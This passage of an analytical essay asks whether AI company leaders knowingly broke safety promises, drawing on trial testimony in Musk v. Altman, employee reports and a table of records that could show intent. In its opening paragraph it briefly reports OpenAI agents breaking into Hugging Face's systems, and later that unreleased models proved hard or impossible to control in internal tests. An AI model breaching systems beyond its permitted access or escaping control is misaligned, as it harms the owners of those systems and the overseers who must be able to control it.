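Executives who signed the statement cannot later say that they did not know about the danger or the pressure to ignore it. Altman's public remarks also suggest that he knew about the danger. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, he called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios. But the statement is evidence only that the signers knew AI was dangerous in general, not that they knew their own company had skipped a promised test.

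Concern, or at least the willingness to express it, was also spread unevenly. By one early count in Mowshowitz's article, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These shares are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Some employees may also have shared the concern but never seen the statement. According to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, almost a quarter, withheld their names. They did so even though some of their chief executives agreed with them. Possible reasons include fear of their employers and fear of public abuse.

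By November, the reported doubts had become more specific. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models were safe to release, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the companies should keep such models for internal use, and others wanted training to stop.

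Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An executive who understands the danger and chooses profit while professing caution would probably count as a moral hypocrite, but one who has lost touch may sincerely believe that the company is careful. The employees could have been describing different executives, and outsiders cannot tell which complaint is true of which executive.

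The sources were also predicting what executives would do with models that the companies had not released. A cautious company would hold those models back. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, while Anthropic's said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". If either company later releases one of these models over its safety staff's objections, the November report will make it hard for its leaders to claim that nobody warned them.

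### What came out in court

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 and accused Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The trial made public emails, text messages and Brockman's private journal, and former insiders testified under oath. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not settle whether each witness's account of OpenAI's safety practices was right.

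The most direct evidence of what a leader knew is the testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. She said Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the deployment safety board, which reviews models internally before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". According to AI Directory, Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and then made sure the safety board reviewed the model anyway.

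If Murati is right that Altman knew the statement was false, he tried to avoid a safety check by deceiving a colleague. That would be much stronger evidence of bad faith than a missed deadline. But he might have misunderstood the lawyers, and a mismatch between two people's accounts cannot rule that out. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If this was the same episode, Murati's testimony contradicts Molo, because she said the review took place.

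The company looks better in Murati's account than its chief executive. Its procedure worked, but only because one senior person doubted what she had heard and checked it. Ali and colleagues found similar informal interventions among ethics staff, but Murati had the rank to insist. An employee several levels lower might have believed the chief executive or been afraid to check.

Murati also complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This resembles Brunsson's account of an organization that tells each group what it wants to hear, but her allegation concerns one person. Murati had still wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart.

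Other testimony described executives acting without the board. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication". If she was right, only the executives intended the release, because the board did not know about it. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

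Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that Microsoft made GPT-4 available in India through Bing before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated the model, NeuronFeed reports. The episode was one of the warning signs that led the nonprofit's board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. To call it hypocrisy on OpenAI's part, we would need to know whether anyone with authority there had approved the early release, or had learned of it and let it continue. It could instead have been a coordination failure between the two companies.

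Campbell also testified that OpenAI had gradually become "more like a product-focused organization", and she left in 2024 after it disbanded her team. Such a change can happen through many small decisions, each with its own reason, without anyone deciding to care less about safety. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that its approach to safety was probably better than xAI's, though she was speculating.

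### Records that would settle intent

Two weeks into the trial, no "smoking-gun document" had appeared, and the case had come to depend on whether to believe Musk or Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Memories of a conversation three years earlier are poor evidence of what somebody intended. Records from the time are better, especially if their authors did not expect the public to read them.

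Even private records are uncertain evidence of intent. In a June 2015 email to Musk, Altman proposed an AI lab in which "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to The Verge (2026). The email is some evidence that the commitment was more than publicity, since Altman was not addressing the public. But he wanted Musk's backing, so he still had a reason to say what Musk would like to hear. The email is also too old to be evidence of what he believed when OpenAI released a particular model.

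To judge a specific promise, we would want records from before the company made it, from when the company was supposed to carry it out, and from when keeping it meant giving up something else the company wanted.

| Record | What would suggest pretence | What would suggest an honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Board minutes from before the promise | Directors discussed how it would look and agreed not to carry it out | Directors named someone to carry it out and set a date |
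| Budgets, staff and computing power | Leaders knew the work had no resources and kept advertising it | Leaders provided resources, but a department spent them elsewhere |
| Release schedules | Leaders never allowed time for a test they had promised | Earlier delays used up the time for the test |
| Safety advice before a release | Leaders read a warning, then told the public that there were no concerns | The warning never reached them, or they answered it with evidence |
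| Drafts of public statements | An author removed a known problem in order to mislead readers | The author asked the safety team and repeated its mistaken answer |

Records of who received a document are as important as the document. A safety report that stayed in one department shows what that department knew. If the chief executive replied to the report, the chief executive knew too. Without these records, critics could combine one employee's warning with another's cheerful announcement and conclude that "the company" was lying, when neither employee had seen what the other wrote. Hormio might still call the announcement dishonest, but that would not show that the person who made it intended to deceive anyone.

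A single rejected warning from safety staff proves little, because they can be wrong, and a company that never overruled them would have given them complete control of its releases. But if leaders reject every warning that would delay a model, accept all the others, and rarely write down a reason, it is hard to believe they are weighing the advice on its merits.

The absence of a record is also ambiguous, because leaders who intend to mislead have a reason not to write things down, and since Musk's lawsuit, so do honest leaders who fear another one. In a lawsuit, each side also looks for evidence that helps it win, which may have little to do with safety. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could investigate more systematically, but they would need to see minutes, budgets and rejected advice as well as models, and be free to report what they found.
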